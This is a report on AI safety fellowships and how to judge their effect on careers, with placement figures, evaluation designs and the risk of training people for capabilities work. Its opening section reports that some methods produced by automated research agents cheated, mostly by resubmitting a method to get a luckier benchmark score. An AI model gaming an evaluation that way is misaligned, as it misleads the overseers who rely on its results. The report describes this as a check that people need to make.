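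Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested how much alignment research AI agents can do themselves. They gave teams of five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, one failure at a time to work on, such as deception or sycophancy (the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief). Each agent read earlier research, wrote a short paper proposing a training method, and used the method to train a small open model for about 30 minutes. The agent then received the model's score on publicly available safety benchmarks and tried again, repeating the process for up to 48 hours. The agents reduced all ten failures they worked on. Their methods also worked on a benchmark they had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

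For comparison, the researchers paid 28 people $150 an hour to propose methods. All had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year, 2.5 years on average, and had written a paper on one of the failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea and proposed 30, covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, which took the agents 6.4 hours on average. At about $4 an hour for each agent, a team of five cost roughly $130, excluding the chips that train the model, while one person's idea cost up to $1,200.

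These 28 people had about the experience that a talented fellow might have a year or two after MATS, so the result is directly relevant to what fellowships produce. The agents also did not need such people to supply ideas. They did about as well in 30 runs where they chose their own idea as in 30 that began from a human one.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' winning method was the best of about 150 attempts, so luck inflates its score. The agents also relied on earlier human discoveries. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods built on a single earlier approach. Removing the initial literature review lowered performance by nearly nine percentage points, though Chen and colleagues tried this only once.

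More importantly, agents can improve a score only where someone has built a good test. A new or rare failure has no benchmark, and some failures may appear only when an AI system works for days. Chen and colleagues suggest that people should choose or build the benchmarks, let agents search for methods, and then refine the best methods. A fellowship that follows this advice would spend less time teaching people to run experiments and more on finding failures that nobody can measure yet. It would also teach fellows to check the agents' work, since 2.4% of the 1,601 methods involved cheating, mostly by resubmitting the same method and hoping for a luckier score.

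Current models are much weaker at judging which safety research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) compared models' choices between proposals in 92 pairs with those of experienced safety researchers. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing and an estimated 77% for another researcher. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored close to 50%, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

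The gap between people and models is less certain than those figures suggest, because with so few pairs, each model's score could be off by about ten points either way. The researchers also found the task hard, agreeing only 53% of the time before they discussed the proposals. Baig and colleagues raised agreement to 77% by keeping only the pairs on which people felt confident and the scores were far apart. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* doubted that either side had the resources to form a considered opinion.

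Tests in other fields give conflicting results on which part of research taste AI lacks. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models design better political economy studies than those a leading political scientist has published, but mostly fail to pick better questions. In *TasteVal* (2026), the best model beat human experts at designing experiments on a problem it was given. By contrast, *IdeaTaste* (2026), which compares more than 90,000 AI proposals with papers published in 2026, found that the models chose much the same topics as human researchers but rarely the same concrete approaches. Expert reviewers marked the models' proposals down most on their chance of success.

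MATS's employers are betting on people who can set a research agenda, and two of these three results support them. People's advantage over AI in this area may not last long. Hall and Myers cite analyses in which AI's ability to direct its own research has doubled every three months since December 2025. At that rate, it would double about once during a 12-week fellowship. For now, employers need people. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

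The forum reader who guessed that half of new entrants may never catch up with AI expects it to surpass top human experts at research around 2028. One person replied that very little of the good done by people in AI safety comes from their research, and that most of it comes from helping others understand the risks and what might be done about them. The reader accepted that the argument about catching up applies much less to policy and communications. Someone who explains AI to a Senate committee depends on trust and personal contacts, which an AI agent cannot easily take over.

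The reader's strongest point about researchers is that a newcomer who can't contribute to a project gives an experienced researcher no reason to mentor them, and so never gets the chance to improve. Others answer that entrants often become useful within a year. But most of that experience dates from when juniors could make themselves useful by running experiments, which agents now do for $4 an hour. Still, newcomers are finding other work. Chen Yueh-Han and Hasan Baig both did their studies of automated research as fellows in Anthropic's training programme.

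## Evidence that programmes change careers

Nadia, the engineer who moved from a bank in Manchester to a lab's safety team, can tell MATS where she works now and how much she thinks the fellowship helped. But she can't observe the career she would have had if MATS had turned her down, which p0 stands for in the formula for added years. Talent organisations publish plenty of figures on where their alumni work and some surveys of what alumni think a programme did for them, but very little on what would have happened without it.

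### Where alumni work now

Placement rates are hard to compare because each organisation counts different people and accepts different jobs. MATS reports on its home page, *We build the field of AI safety*, that 79% of its more than 700 alumni work in AI safety and security. On another page of its site it gives 75% for alumni from before 2026, and in a recruitment notice for summer 2026 it gave 80% for those who had finished before 2025. The home page doesn't define safety work or explain how MATS found out what its alumni do.

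GovAI's figure is lower, but its test is stricter. According to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), about 60% of its alumni have settled into a longer-term role in AI governance a year after the fellowship. Most of the other 40% are in graduate school, temporary jobs or other fields, and GovAI counts AI safety work outside governance as another field. A former fellow who starts a PhD on AI regulation lowers GovAI's rate but might count as a success by another programme's measure.

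BlueDot Impact advertises that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles" within six months of a course, but does not define "impactful". LASR Labs, a research programme in London, tells applicants that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security. That figure could include people who left the field after three months.

In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay tried to apply one measure to nine fellowships, including MATS, GovAI, Pivotal and ERA, a research fellowship in Cambridge. He reviewed 647 LinkedIn profiles of current and former fellows and found that about 80% were working in AI safety. He produced this figure quickly, using AI tools and his own judgement, and when a reader asked for his definition, he replied that he had been "eyeballing it a bit". His sample also leaves out anyone who never listed the fellowship on LinkedIn, and people who have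 left the field have less reason to list it.

Clay's counts of repeat fellowships are more reliable. Of the 647 people, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship, so adding up the alumni of several programmes counts many people more than once. About 11% went on to another fellowship, including 7% of the MATS group and 20% of the ERA group. Clay thought this inefficient, because he had chosen fellowships that should lead straight to a job. A commenter disagreed, saying that some people need three months to change career and others six.

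Few organisations publish a response rate, but MATS did for a 2024 survey of alumni from its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. Seventy-two alumni replied, 46% of the total. Of these, 78% said they were in alignment work, meaning research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The placement rate falls to 49% if only jobs and internships count, because the other 29% were doing research independently. Independent researchers may have no employer and no income beyond short-term grants, an arrangement one respondent had tried and found too stressful.

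The survey's 72 replies, a 46% response rate, imply about 157 alumni, so roughly 85 did not answer. The true share working in alignment could be anywhere from 36%, if none of those 85 did, to 90%, if all of them did. Both extremes are unlikely, but people who have left a field may be less inclined to fill in a survey about it. If the 85 were half as likely as the respondents to work in alignment, the share would be 57%.

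*MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* covers fellows who had stayed on for further funded research. By December 2024, 22% were doing a PhD and 17% still had not found employment. Most of the group had been aiming for a frontier lab, but MATS found no clear case of someone who planned to join one and did. MATS has grown a great deal since then, so these results are weak evidence of its chances of placing a fellow today.

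### What people say influenced them

In 2020 and 2023, staff at Coefficient Giving surveyed people who were already doing important work on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, and asked how they had got there, rather than following a programme's alumni. Respondents included employees of AI labs, staff at technical and policy organisations, and promising people early in their careers. The team ran the surveys partly to evaluate its own grants.

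One question asked people to list, without prompting, the four most important influences on their career. They could name anything, including a partner or their own curiosity. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* reports that 60% of the 329 respondents in 2023 named at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding.

| Influence | Respondents naming it | Share of 329 |
|---|---|---|
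| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| EA Global and EAGx conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| William MacAskill's writing | 17 | 5% |
| Lightcone, which runs the forum LessWrong | 15 | 5% |
| Peter Singer's writing | 14 | 4% |
| Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving | 14 | 4% |
| Nick Bostrom's writing | 12 | 4% |
| Toby Ord's writing | 12 | 4% |
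| Redwood Research | 9 | 3% |
| SERI MATS, an early form of MATS | 6 | 2% |
| Atlas Fellowship | 6 | 2% |
| AGI Safety Fundamentals, online course | 5 | 2% |

The top three are student societies, a careers charity and a series of conferences. All of them reach people well before a fellowship does. This ranking supports Bergal's view that deliberate efforts can change careers, but it is weak evidence that research fellowships in particular do so.

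The survey also doesn't show that fellowships fail. The answers mostly reflect what happened between 2020 and 2022, and MATS held its first programme in the winter of 2021–22, so few of the 329 respondents can have attended. To judge MATS from this survey, we would need to know how many of them did, because six out of ten would be impressive but six out of 60 would not.

Bergal lists several reasons to distrust the percentages. Her team found respondents ad hoc, partly through the organisations it was trying to evaluate. People who knew that Coefficient Giving was asking may also have thought first of projects it funded. The team tries to correct for some of this when it uses the data. Bergal also warns against treating the results as current, because many people used to come to AI safety through effective altruism and now more often encounter it directly.

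The survey is also limited because it reached people who had entered the field or were likely to, and left out those who had the same influences but went elsewhere. Suppose 80 people in AI safety credit their university group. That would be a remarkable one in five if 400 students had passed through such groups, but only one in 500 if 40,000 had, and some of those 80 would have entered the field anyway.

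Bergal also collected career histories, which she says she chose partly to make her case. They show how hard it is to divide the credit. Neel Nanda, now a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, came across LessWrong at 14, met people in the community at a summer camp at 17 or 18, and joined the effective altruism group at Cambridge. He still expected to go into finance. A call with 80,000 Hours in his second year persuaded him to explore AI safety without first being certain about it. The call also put him in touch with people in the field, some of whom he already knew but had never thought to contact. He nearly accepted a full-time job at the trading firm Jane Street but chose a year of internships instead, and Anthropic hired him afterwards.

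Several organisations could list Nanda as a success. Without the call, he might be a trader, or someone he already knew might have led him to the same career. The pandemic also contributed by making a master's degree less appealing. Catherine Brewer, who works on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, gave an answer that fits the formula better because it provides a value for t. She guessed that having people at Oxford who already thought about AI safety led her to take it seriously perhaps six months sooner.

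In its 2024 alumni survey, MATS asked more directly about its own influence, and 78% said that a publication of theirs "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. That figure combines two very different answers, since someone who thought there was a one-in-five chance that MATS made the difference could truthfully answer "possibly". When asked about speed, 10% said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. These answers are about papers, so they don't directly measure how much sooner people entered the field.

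The survey also found that 54% of respondents had applied for a job since MATS and got past the first round of interviews. Of those who gave details, 64% had accepted an offer. Alumni reported that MATS had made no difference to their progress in 8% of cases. Others credited it with improving their research or technical skills (49%) or giving them credentials that employers recognise (38%). These accounts are plausible and fit what employers told MATS about trusting people whose work a colleague has seen. But they don't distinguish fellows who got a job because of MATS from those who would have got a slightly worse job a few months later without the programme.

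A few alumni described unwelcome effects. One thought they would have improved more as an engineer by staying in their old job. Another found the programme slightly negative overall because it left them feeling out of place in the field. In one of the survey's clearest reports of a changed career, a third alumnus said they probably would not have gone into technical research without MATS, but put the chance that the change was for the better at less than 70%.

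People in the field often use "counterfactual" to mean "important". In ERA's *Alumni outcomes*, a former fellow writes that the programme had "a big counterfactual impact" on a research project, then describes helpful advice from a research manager, speakers and other fellows. The advice may well have improved the work, but the fellow can only guess how the project would have gone without the programme.

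### Plans before admission

Picking determined people who would have done well anyway can make a programme that changes nobody's career look excellent. This is selection bias.

In the 2024 survey of MATS alumni, 30% said they would have taken part without a stipend, which had recently been $4,800 a month. Anyone willing to do months of unpaid research probably had a fair chance of entering the field by another route. The answers may exaggerate how determined fellows were, because alumni already knew how useful the programme had been, and some had savings or a job to return to.

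Asking people about their plans before a programme can change those plans gives a better idea of p0. At the start of its winter 2023–24 round, MATS asked fellows what they would most likely have been doing otherwise. More than a third said independent alignment research, about 24% without a mentor and 13% with one. A further 21% said they would have been working at a technology company outside alignment, and 13% taking classes. The question covered only that winter, and some of the independent researchers might have run out of money by the spring.

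Kidd similarly thinks the right comparison for MATS is with junior researchers who apply for funding and move to a research hub in the hope of finding a mentor. Many of them would count as working in AI safety with or without MATS. In the formula they belong with the early arrivals, and the fellowship would mainly help them progress faster and do better research. The formula leaves out improvements in research quality, so a study that counted only entries into the field would undervalue a programme that made its fellows much better researchers.

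The most informative evaluation of this kind is BlueDot Impact's. *2022 AI alignment course impact* covers 342 participants, accepted from 450 applications, at a cost of about £440 each. Staff judged from the CVs, AI safety experience and career plans in the application forms that 18 participants were already working on AI safety. In 2024 they looked up every participant online and sent out a survey, and found 123 working on it more or less full-time, an increase of 105.

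BlueDot then looked at what those 105 people had written before the course. Eighty-five had already wanted to work in AI safety and had tentative plans to enter the field. The other 20 had either intended to do something else or done no career planning. BlueDot believes that most of the 20 would not be in the field without the course, and that the course helped the 85 find good roles sooner and do better in them.

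| Method | People added | Share of participants | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare participants before and after | 105 | 31% | £1,400 |
| Count only those with no earlier plan to enter | 20 | 6% | £7,500 |

The cost per person is the total cost of the course, at £440 for each of the 342 participants, divided by the number of people in the second column. The lower estimate is only a fifth of the higher one, but £7,500 per added career would still be very cheap. The cost would remain very low even if only half of the 20 people changed direction because of the course.

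The 20 could be too low or too high. Many people never carry out tentative plans, and some of the 85 may have become researchers only because of the course. Applicants to an AI safety course also have a reason to say they want to work in the field, which would move people from the 20 to the 85 and make the course look less effective than it was. On the other hand, some of the 20 might have become interested in AI safety anyway in the winter after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, as many people who had never taken a course did.

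Jamie Bernardi, who helped run the course, later wrote that organisers can never know which steps participants took because of it, since people enrol when they are already interested. But BlueDot also had application forms from the 108 people it did not offer a place. Staff could have looked up these people in the same way and compared them with participants who had similar plans. If 25% of participants with tentative plans entered the field but only 15% of similar people without an offer did, the course would deserve some credit for the 85 as well. The comparison would still favour the course if BlueDot had turned down the weaker applicants, so the design below uses only applicants near the admissions cutoff.

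### Comparing people just above and below the line

The audit of 17 talent programmes found none that had published results for a comparison group. Yet selective programmes already score applicants and reject most of them, so they could use the rejected applicants as a comparison group.

The invented fellowship has 100 places, and 1,000 people apply. Staff score each application out of 100 and accept everyone with at least 80. Eighteen months later, 80 of the 100 fellows (80%) work in AI safety, compared with 90 of the 900 rejected applicants (10%). But the rejected group includes people who scored 20 and had little chance of entering the field.

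An analyst therefore compares only applicants near the cutoff. Of the 30 applicants who scored 80 to 82 and were accepted, 21 (70%) now work in AI safety. Of the 30 who scored 77 to 79 and were rejected, 15 (50%) now do. The two groups had similar scores, so the gap of 20 percentage points between them is a much better estimate of p1 − p0 for these applicants than the gap of 70 percentage points between everyone accepted and everyone rejected.

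A more refined method, regression discontinuity, uses a wider range of scores. The analyst plots outcomes against scores, fits one line to the accepted applicants and another to the rejected ones, and measures the jump between the lines at the cutoff of 80. This accounts for people with higher scores tending to do better whether or not they are accepted.

Both methods assume that a few points' difference in score is a weak predictor of a person's prospects, and some evidence supports this. A senior researcher who later re-rated the promise of 60 junior AI safety researchers typically changed their ratings by more than a point on a ten-point scale. The two who did best had initially been rated "somewhat above average" and "below average". Kidd has also written that many applicants MATS rejects are very proficient researchers or engineers, some with experience in AI safety.

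Economists and sociologists have used this design to study similar schemes. *The Matthew Effect in Science Funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) compared researchers in the Netherlands who had narrowly won or narrowly missed an early-career grant. Over the next eight years, the winners received more than twice as much research funding as the others. *The Effects of Business Accelerators on Venture Performance* (Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee, 2018) studied a start-up programme and found that companies did better when they got entrepreneurship training along with money and office space, but found no effect from money and office space alone. A talent organisation could use the same method to test whether its fellows benefit from mentoring or would do as well with just a grant and office space.

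Part of the gap in the Dutch study arose because people who narrowly missed a grant stopped applying for others. The same could happen in AI safety. If some applicants give up on the field because MATS rejected them, comparing them with accepted applicants will overstate how much MATS helped the people it accepted. An analyst could correct for this by asking rejected applicants whether they had kept applying.

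Rejected applicants may also join another programme, as Clay's figures on repeat fellowships suggest. In the invented example, suppose ten of the 15 rejected applicants who reached the field did so after a rival fellowship accepted them. The 20-point gap would then measure what this fellowship adds when the rival also exists, which is useful to a funder deciding whether to renew a single grant. A funder who wants to know what fellowships achieve as a whole would need to estimate how many of those ten would have entered the field without any fellowship. If none would have, the rate among rejected applicants would drop from 50% to 17%, and the gap would grow to 53 points.

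Competition for jobs pushes the result the other way. Suppose an employer with one vacancy chooses an accepted applicant over a rejected one because of the fellowship's name. This shifts one job from the rejected group to the accepted group, which widens the gap between them without adding anyone to the field. Comparing applicants can improve the estimate of p1 − p0, but estimating d still requires asking employers.

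The biggest practical obstacle is small sample sizes. With 30 people on each side of the line, chance could easily produce a gap of 20 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about minus 4 to 44. With 300 on each side, the interval would be 12 to 28. A single programme would need several years to collect that many people near the line, but several programmes could combine their data. GovAI alone received 18,000 applications in 2025, nearly twice as many as the year before, and hosted 81 seasonal fellows.

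MATS poses a further difficulty because it has no single admissions cutoff. Its mentors choose their own fellows, and in winter 2023–24 their acceptance rates ranged from 2.6% to 33%. An analyst would therefore have to compare people who applied to the same mentor. The results would also describe only borderline applicants. They could help MATS decide whether to take 130 fellows instead of 120, but would reveal less about its most promising fellows, who were never close to rejection.

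A programme can do all of this without changing how it admits people. Staff can look up old applicants' jobs and publications, which are mostly public online, though they may need new consent to use application data for research. An organisation could guard against publishing only good news by stating in advance how it will define success and having someone who doesn't know which applicants got in classify their careers.

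### Drawing lots

A lottery would give a more reliable answer. Suppose the invented fellowship accepts its 80 best applicants as usual, judges the next 40 to be about equally good, and fills its last 20 places by drawing names from those 40. Only luck separates the 20 winners from the 20 losers, so any lasting difference between large enough groups must come from winning or losing the place. After five rounds, each group would have 100 people. If 65 of the winners and 45 of the losers worked in AI safety 18 months later, chance would be an unlikely explanation.

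Readers of the audit proposed something like this for MATS. The MATS chief executive expected artificial general intelligence, AI able to do most of what people can, within a few years. He argued that every cohort therefore matters, and that even slightly worse fellows could waste the best mentors' time. Those mentors are volunteers who insist on choosing their fellows, and MATS cannot force a fellow on them. The outcomes he cares about most, such as new organisations and leading research, also take six to 18 months to appear.

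His point about mentors is serious, since MATS depends on them and could lose them. A mentor could still fill most places themselves and agree to a draw for the last one, between two applicants they would be happy to supervise. If the mentor's ranking of those two is mostly noise, the mentor loses almost nothing by the draw. The argument from urgency is weaker. MATS is planning further rounds and spends tens of millions of dollars a year, so an answer after 18 months could still improve several cohorts. Urgency is also no reason to avoid studying past applicants, which would disrupt nobody's work.

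Applicants might find a lottery unfair, especially anyone who would have won the last place on merit. Organisers could announce the rules beforehand and give the losers a certificate saying they had met the standard for admission. The certificate would make rejection less discouraging and help people find jobs. But it would also give them part of what the fellowship offers, which would shrink the difference the lottery was meant to measure.

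If a programme is mainly meant to get people into AI safety sooner, the outcome to measure is the time until their first job in the field. Suppose the lottery's winners typically take six months and the losers who eventually enter the field take 14. Then t is roughly eight months, and the same study provides p0. Counting only who is in the field after five years could miss this benefit, because the losers might have caught up by then.

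Some organisations are starting to collect better data. ML4Good says it will try to follow up rejected applicants from its next cohort. GovAI has built its first comprehensive database of alumni careers and plans to use it to refine its outreach, selection and career support. In September 2026, MATS set out to hire an analyst, who must be able to recognise selection effects. The job includes cleaning up and combining past records from the systems MATS uses to choose fellows and mentors. If those records include scores for the people MATS turned away, the analyst could start with applicants from 2024, whose careers have had two years to diverge.

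## Steering participants to safety jobs, and the risk of feeding AI development

Even if an evaluation proved that MATS changes careers, it might not show whether those changes make AI safer. By the end of her fellowship, Nadia can train language models, run experiments on them and write up the results. The lab that put her on its safety team could have used the same skills in pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, when it learns from enormous amounts of text. If she had worked on pretraining, MATS would have helped speed up the technology whose risks it wants to reduce.

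### What a programme can influence

Steering begins with admissions. In 2023 MATS responded to critics who feared that programmes like it were drawing people into AI who would then help make AI more powerful. MATS said it advertised mainly by word of mouth, in AI safety chat groups, and on job boards and forums for people already worried about the risks. Applicants needed about as much background as an introductory safety course provides and had to answer complex questions on the subject. MATS also kept its grants well below industry internship pay, which made it less attractive to people who only wanted a job in AI.

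The stipend has since risen by almost half, to about $7,000 a month for summer 2027. By 2023 MATS had also started advertising more widely, on Twitter and on the YouTube and TikTok channels of Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. A narrow search mostly finds committed people, who need the programme least. Advertising widely reaches people the field would otherwise have missed, though some of them will care less about safety.

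A programme can steer even the people it turns down. According to a comment under *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Kairos has worded its decision emails to keep some applicants from reading too much into a rejection and to nudge others towards work that might suit them better.

MATS's mentors pick their own fellows, so MATS steers them largely by choosing the mentors. After the winter 2023–24 programme, MATS planned to set up an advisory board for mentor selection and to support mentors in AI governance. It also wanted to reduce the dominance of interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

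The choice of mentor matters partly because a mentor can become an employer. Adam Kaufman met Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research at a retreat for Harvard and MIT students, did MATS at Redwood and has worked there since. He told Bergal that the chance to intern at Redwood had been necessary for him to take a full-time job there.

*AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, published by Garg in December 2026, examines what participants are being trained for. Garg had been applying for AI safety posts for months, mostly without success, and had read a great many project descriptions. Garg counted the projects and mentor streams that MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp list publicly, and labelled the research themes of each. Garg treats every project as a bet by the field on what its next researchers should learn. The essay first discusses mechanistic interpretability,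 the attempt to explain how the parts of a model produce its behaviour.

The topics of participants' projects affect how easily they could later move into capabilities work. SPAR listed 137 projects for spring 2026. In one, two researchers at Berkeley supervise an attempt to detect internal signs of deception or power-seeking in a model and stop harmful actions before they happen. Another studies other kinds of regulation for lessons on screening orders for synthetic DNA. The first project teaches participants to analyse the internals of a language model, a skill many AI companies would pay for, while the second teaches almost nothing that a pretraining team could use. Project lists show what mentors want done, so they are only a rough guide to what participants learn. Some projects attract nobody, and a part-time SPAR project takes far less time than a MATS stream.

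Programmes also decide whom participants meet. By late 2024 MATS had held a career fair at each of its last four programmes, yet 39% of the alumni it surveyed said they would benefit from job recommendations. The London team arranged a formal visit to Google DeepMind for fellows on the spring 2024 extension, who met leading safety researchers and pitched their projects. Informal encouragement can matter as much. Gabriel Wu, who does alignment research at OpenAI, told Bergal that students in Harvard's AI safety group had made sure he applied for things, and that several people later persuaded him to join OpenAI.

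Not everyone thinks programmes should steer people towards labs. *Don't just aim for frontier labs* describes a "factory-gate fallacy", the idea that safety work ends where the model is made. It argues that safety depends on how a system fits the setting where people use it, so the organisations that deploy it need some of the expertise. One commenter under Bergal's post hoped that recent recruitment would produce few new lab employees, and called that "a plus not a minus".

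Funding after a programme ends gives participants time to wait for a safety job instead of taking the first offer. Pivotal's *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London* reports that 70% of recent fellows are on fully funded extensions of up to six months. At MATS, further funding and mentorship often go to fellows in the largest shared stream, whose topics include security and ways to contain a misbehaving model. A funder can also attach conditions. For example, it could pay for six more months of work on detecting deception but not for a project that mainly makes a model better at writing code.

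### Where the influence ends

All of this works only while the programme has something the participant wants. Once the extension runs out, Nadia can take any job she likes. Programmes also know little about what participants do afterwards. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* lists as open questions how many alumni still work in AI safety after one, two or three years, and which fellowships send people to which labs.

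Frontier labs pay far more than most nonprofits and universities, and often add shares in the company, though a few nonprofits, such as METR, can compete. MATS once used this pay gap to deter uncommitted applicants, but the same gap gives fellows a reason to join the labs when they leave. One alumnus in the 2024 survey was about to join an Anthropic team that builds deliberately flawed models to study them. Their reasons included the hope of informing future safety policy, engineering experience at a frontier lab, career capital and savings.

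The skills needed for safety work and AI development also overlap. After winter 2023–24, MATS planned to test more applicants for software engineering ability, which every AI company wants. An applicant who recorded the application process in *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025) had two references that would have done just as well for a job in industry. One was from the manager of an internship at an insurance company, which involved attacking AI systems to find their weaknesses, and the other was from a professor who had supervised a conference paper unrelated to safety.

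It is also not always clear which research counts as safety research. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues note that scores on popular machine learning benchmarks closely track model scale, which suggests that most of these benchmarks measure general capability. They ask whether safety benchmarks do too. If one does, a fellow who raises a model's score on it may only have made the model more capable.

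Some people in the field think that progress in safety depends on progress in capabilities. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI?* sets out the view that risks such as deception appear only in the most advanced models, and that some safety techniques work only on models of that size. If so, even a pretraining engineer contributes something to safety by giving safety researchers better models to study. But people who hold this view also want safety to progress faster relative to capabilities, which is hard to achieve if programmes meant for safety keep supplying people for capabilities work.

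### How many alumni work on capabilities

In its 2024 survey, MATS found that one of 72 respondents (1.4%) worked on AI capabilities. The report originally listed five such people, and MATS later published an erratum. Two of the five were outside the survey's scope because they had not completed the programme before winter 2023–24. Two of the other three had replied in September 2024, too late for the statistics, but MATS kept them on the list for openness. If nobody else replied late, including them gives three people out of 74, or 4%.

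A reader of Bergal's post compared the 1.4% with the 49% of respondents who had jobs or internships in alignment, and calculated that there were about three capabilities hires for every 100 safety hires. The number of capabilities hires was so small that two late replies, which raised it from one to three, tripled the rate to about nine per 100.

In the same discussion, someone who calls the programme's graduates "our alumni" gave a later figure from MATS's long-term career data of one alum in a capabilities role for every eight in safety roles, or 12.5 per 100. MATS says 79% of its more than 700 alumni work in safety and security. If the ratio holds for that group, about 70 alumni are in capabilities roles. The commenter doesn't define either category or say how many people the ratio covers, so the rise since 2024 could reflect a real change, a different definition or better data.

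MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies. *Where do MATS alumni go?* describes the respondents as heavily skewed towards engaged and successful alumni, so any ratio based on their answers would probably look too good.

Job labels are also hard to interpret. In 2024 alumni chose their own category, and the three who chose capabilities described quite different jobs. One was on Anthropic's pretraining team, which fits the label. Another did "alignment and pretraining" there, which is partly safety work. The third worked at an incubator for AI safety start-ups, which most people would count as a safety role. Conversely, someone who improves a lab's safety tests will usually count as a safety hire, even if the lab uses those tests to release a more powerful model sooner.

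### Break-even harm

A programme that sends some people into capabilities work can still do more good than harm. Suppose eight participants take safety jobs for every one who takes a capabilities job. The programme breaks even if each capabilities hire undoes the good of eight safety hires. If each undoes the good of two, the programme still gains the equivalent of six safety hires for every capabilities hire. If each undoes the good of ten, it would have been better not to run the programme.

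But the eight-to-one ratio ignores what people would have done without the programme. In the invented fellowship, 80 participants go into safety work, 55 of whom would have done so anyway. Suppose another ten go into capabilities work. The result depends heavily on how many participants would have gone into capabilities work without the fellowship.

| Assumption | Added safety hires | Added capabilities hires | Break-even harm |
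|---|---|---|---|
| Count everyone | 80 | 10 | 8 |
| Nobody would have gone into capabilities without the fellowship | 25 | 10 | 2.5 |
| Eight would have gone into capabilities without it | 25 | 2 | 12.5 |
| Fifteen would have gone into capabilities without it | 25 | −5 | None |

In the last row, the fellowship draws five people away from capabilities work, so it helps on both counts. These figures don't include the benefit of getting the other 55 into safety sooner.

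MATS has argued for something like the third or fourth row. In 2023 it described its typical fellow as a master's or PhD student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics, and expected that most would work in AI whether or not they took part. When asked before the winter 2023–24 programme, 21% of fellows said they would otherwise have been at a technology company outside alignment, which gives this view some support. Not all of those jobs would have advanced AI, though, and a physicist who learns to train models at MATS might never have learned otherwise.

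In 2023 MATS estimated that one additional typical fellow working on safety would offset the harm from five to ten additional typical capabilities researchers. It argued that most capabilities researchers work on things like image generation that make little difference to the danger, and that safety research has more easy discoveries left to make. The commenter who reported the eight-to-one ratio now thinks that one typical safety researcher offsets about 100 typical capabilities researchers, but would not call ten a crazy estimate.

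On these estimates, one capabilities hire undoes between 1% and 20% of the good done by one safety hire. The break-even harm is eight times the good done by one safety hire, which is at least 40 times the estimated harm. Even in the least favourable row of the table, the break-even harm is more than 12 times the estimated harm.

A stricter definition of safety work would shrink the margin. Another commenter under Bergal's post worries about research that keeps today's models well behaved but won't work on much more powerful ones. If such research also helps companies release their models faster, it may do more harm than good, and the people doing it should be counted as capabilities hires. The commenter no longer believes the most extreme version of this argument but knows people who do. If the argument applies to four of every eight safety hires, the ratio of safety to capabilities hires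 falls from 8:1 to 4:5, and the break-even harm falls to 0.8.

Even 0.8 is four times the highest of MATS's estimates. If those estimates are roughly right, no plausible way of classifying alumni would imply that the programme is harmful. The case depends much more on the estimates than on the classification, and nobody has measured the harm from a capabilities hire.

### The neglectedness argument

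The main reason to expect a low figure is that few people work on safety compared with capabilities. A reader of Bergal's post illustrated this with invented numbers. In the example, the world has 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and MATS adds 500 people to each group, a split the reader considered very pessimistic. The safety field grows by half and the capabilities field by a twentieth, so the ratio of capabilities to safety researchers improves from ten to one to seven to one.

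If the ratio is all that matters, the harm from one capabilities hire follows directly:

h = S / C

- h is the number of safety hires' worth of good that one capabilities hire undoes.
- S is the number of safety researchers in the world.
- C is the number of capabilities researchers.

If there are 1,000 safety researchers and 10,000 capabilities researchers, h is 0.1, so one safety researcher offsets ten capabilities researchers. For one to offset 100, there would have to be 100 capabilities researchers for every safety researcher, or some further reason to think that a typical safety researcher achieves more.

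But AI could become dangerous on a date that depends on the absolute speed of development. Suppose that 10,000 capabilities researchers would need 60 months to build a dangerous system, and that making it safe takes 6,000 researcher-years. In 60 months, 1,000 safety researchers would do only 5,000 researcher-years of work, which isn't enough. If 500 people joined each side, the dangerous system would arrive about three months sooner, but by then the 1,500 safety researchers would have done more than 7,100 researcher-years of work, which is enough to make it safe.

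The example works because more researchers can divide the safety work among themselves. Other precautions take a fixed amount of time however many people join the field. Suppose that safety also depends on international inspections, which governments need 58 months to negotiate and set up. Under the original schedule, the inspectors start two months before the dangerous system arrives. After MATS adds 500 people to each side, the ratio improves, but the inspectors start a month after the system arrives.

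Some safety research may have to be done in sequence, because each result depends on the one before. MATS acknowledged this in 2023. Since summer 2022, it had been trying to get as much safety research done in parallel as was prudent, because it expected powerful AI fairly soon. It thought that if there were more time, slower and more careful work in sequence would seem wise, because rapid growth of the field carries risks.

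An even split, however, is far worse than anything MATS has reported. If the same 1,000 people divide eight to one, about 889 go into safety and 111 into capabilities. The dangerous system then arrives 20 days sooner, and the safety field grows by 89%. Twenty days could matter if the inspectors were almost ready, but it is a small loss compared with that growth in the safety field. The actual speed-up is probably smaller, because development also depends on chips and electricity, and a lab that can't hire a MATS graduate will usually hire someone else.

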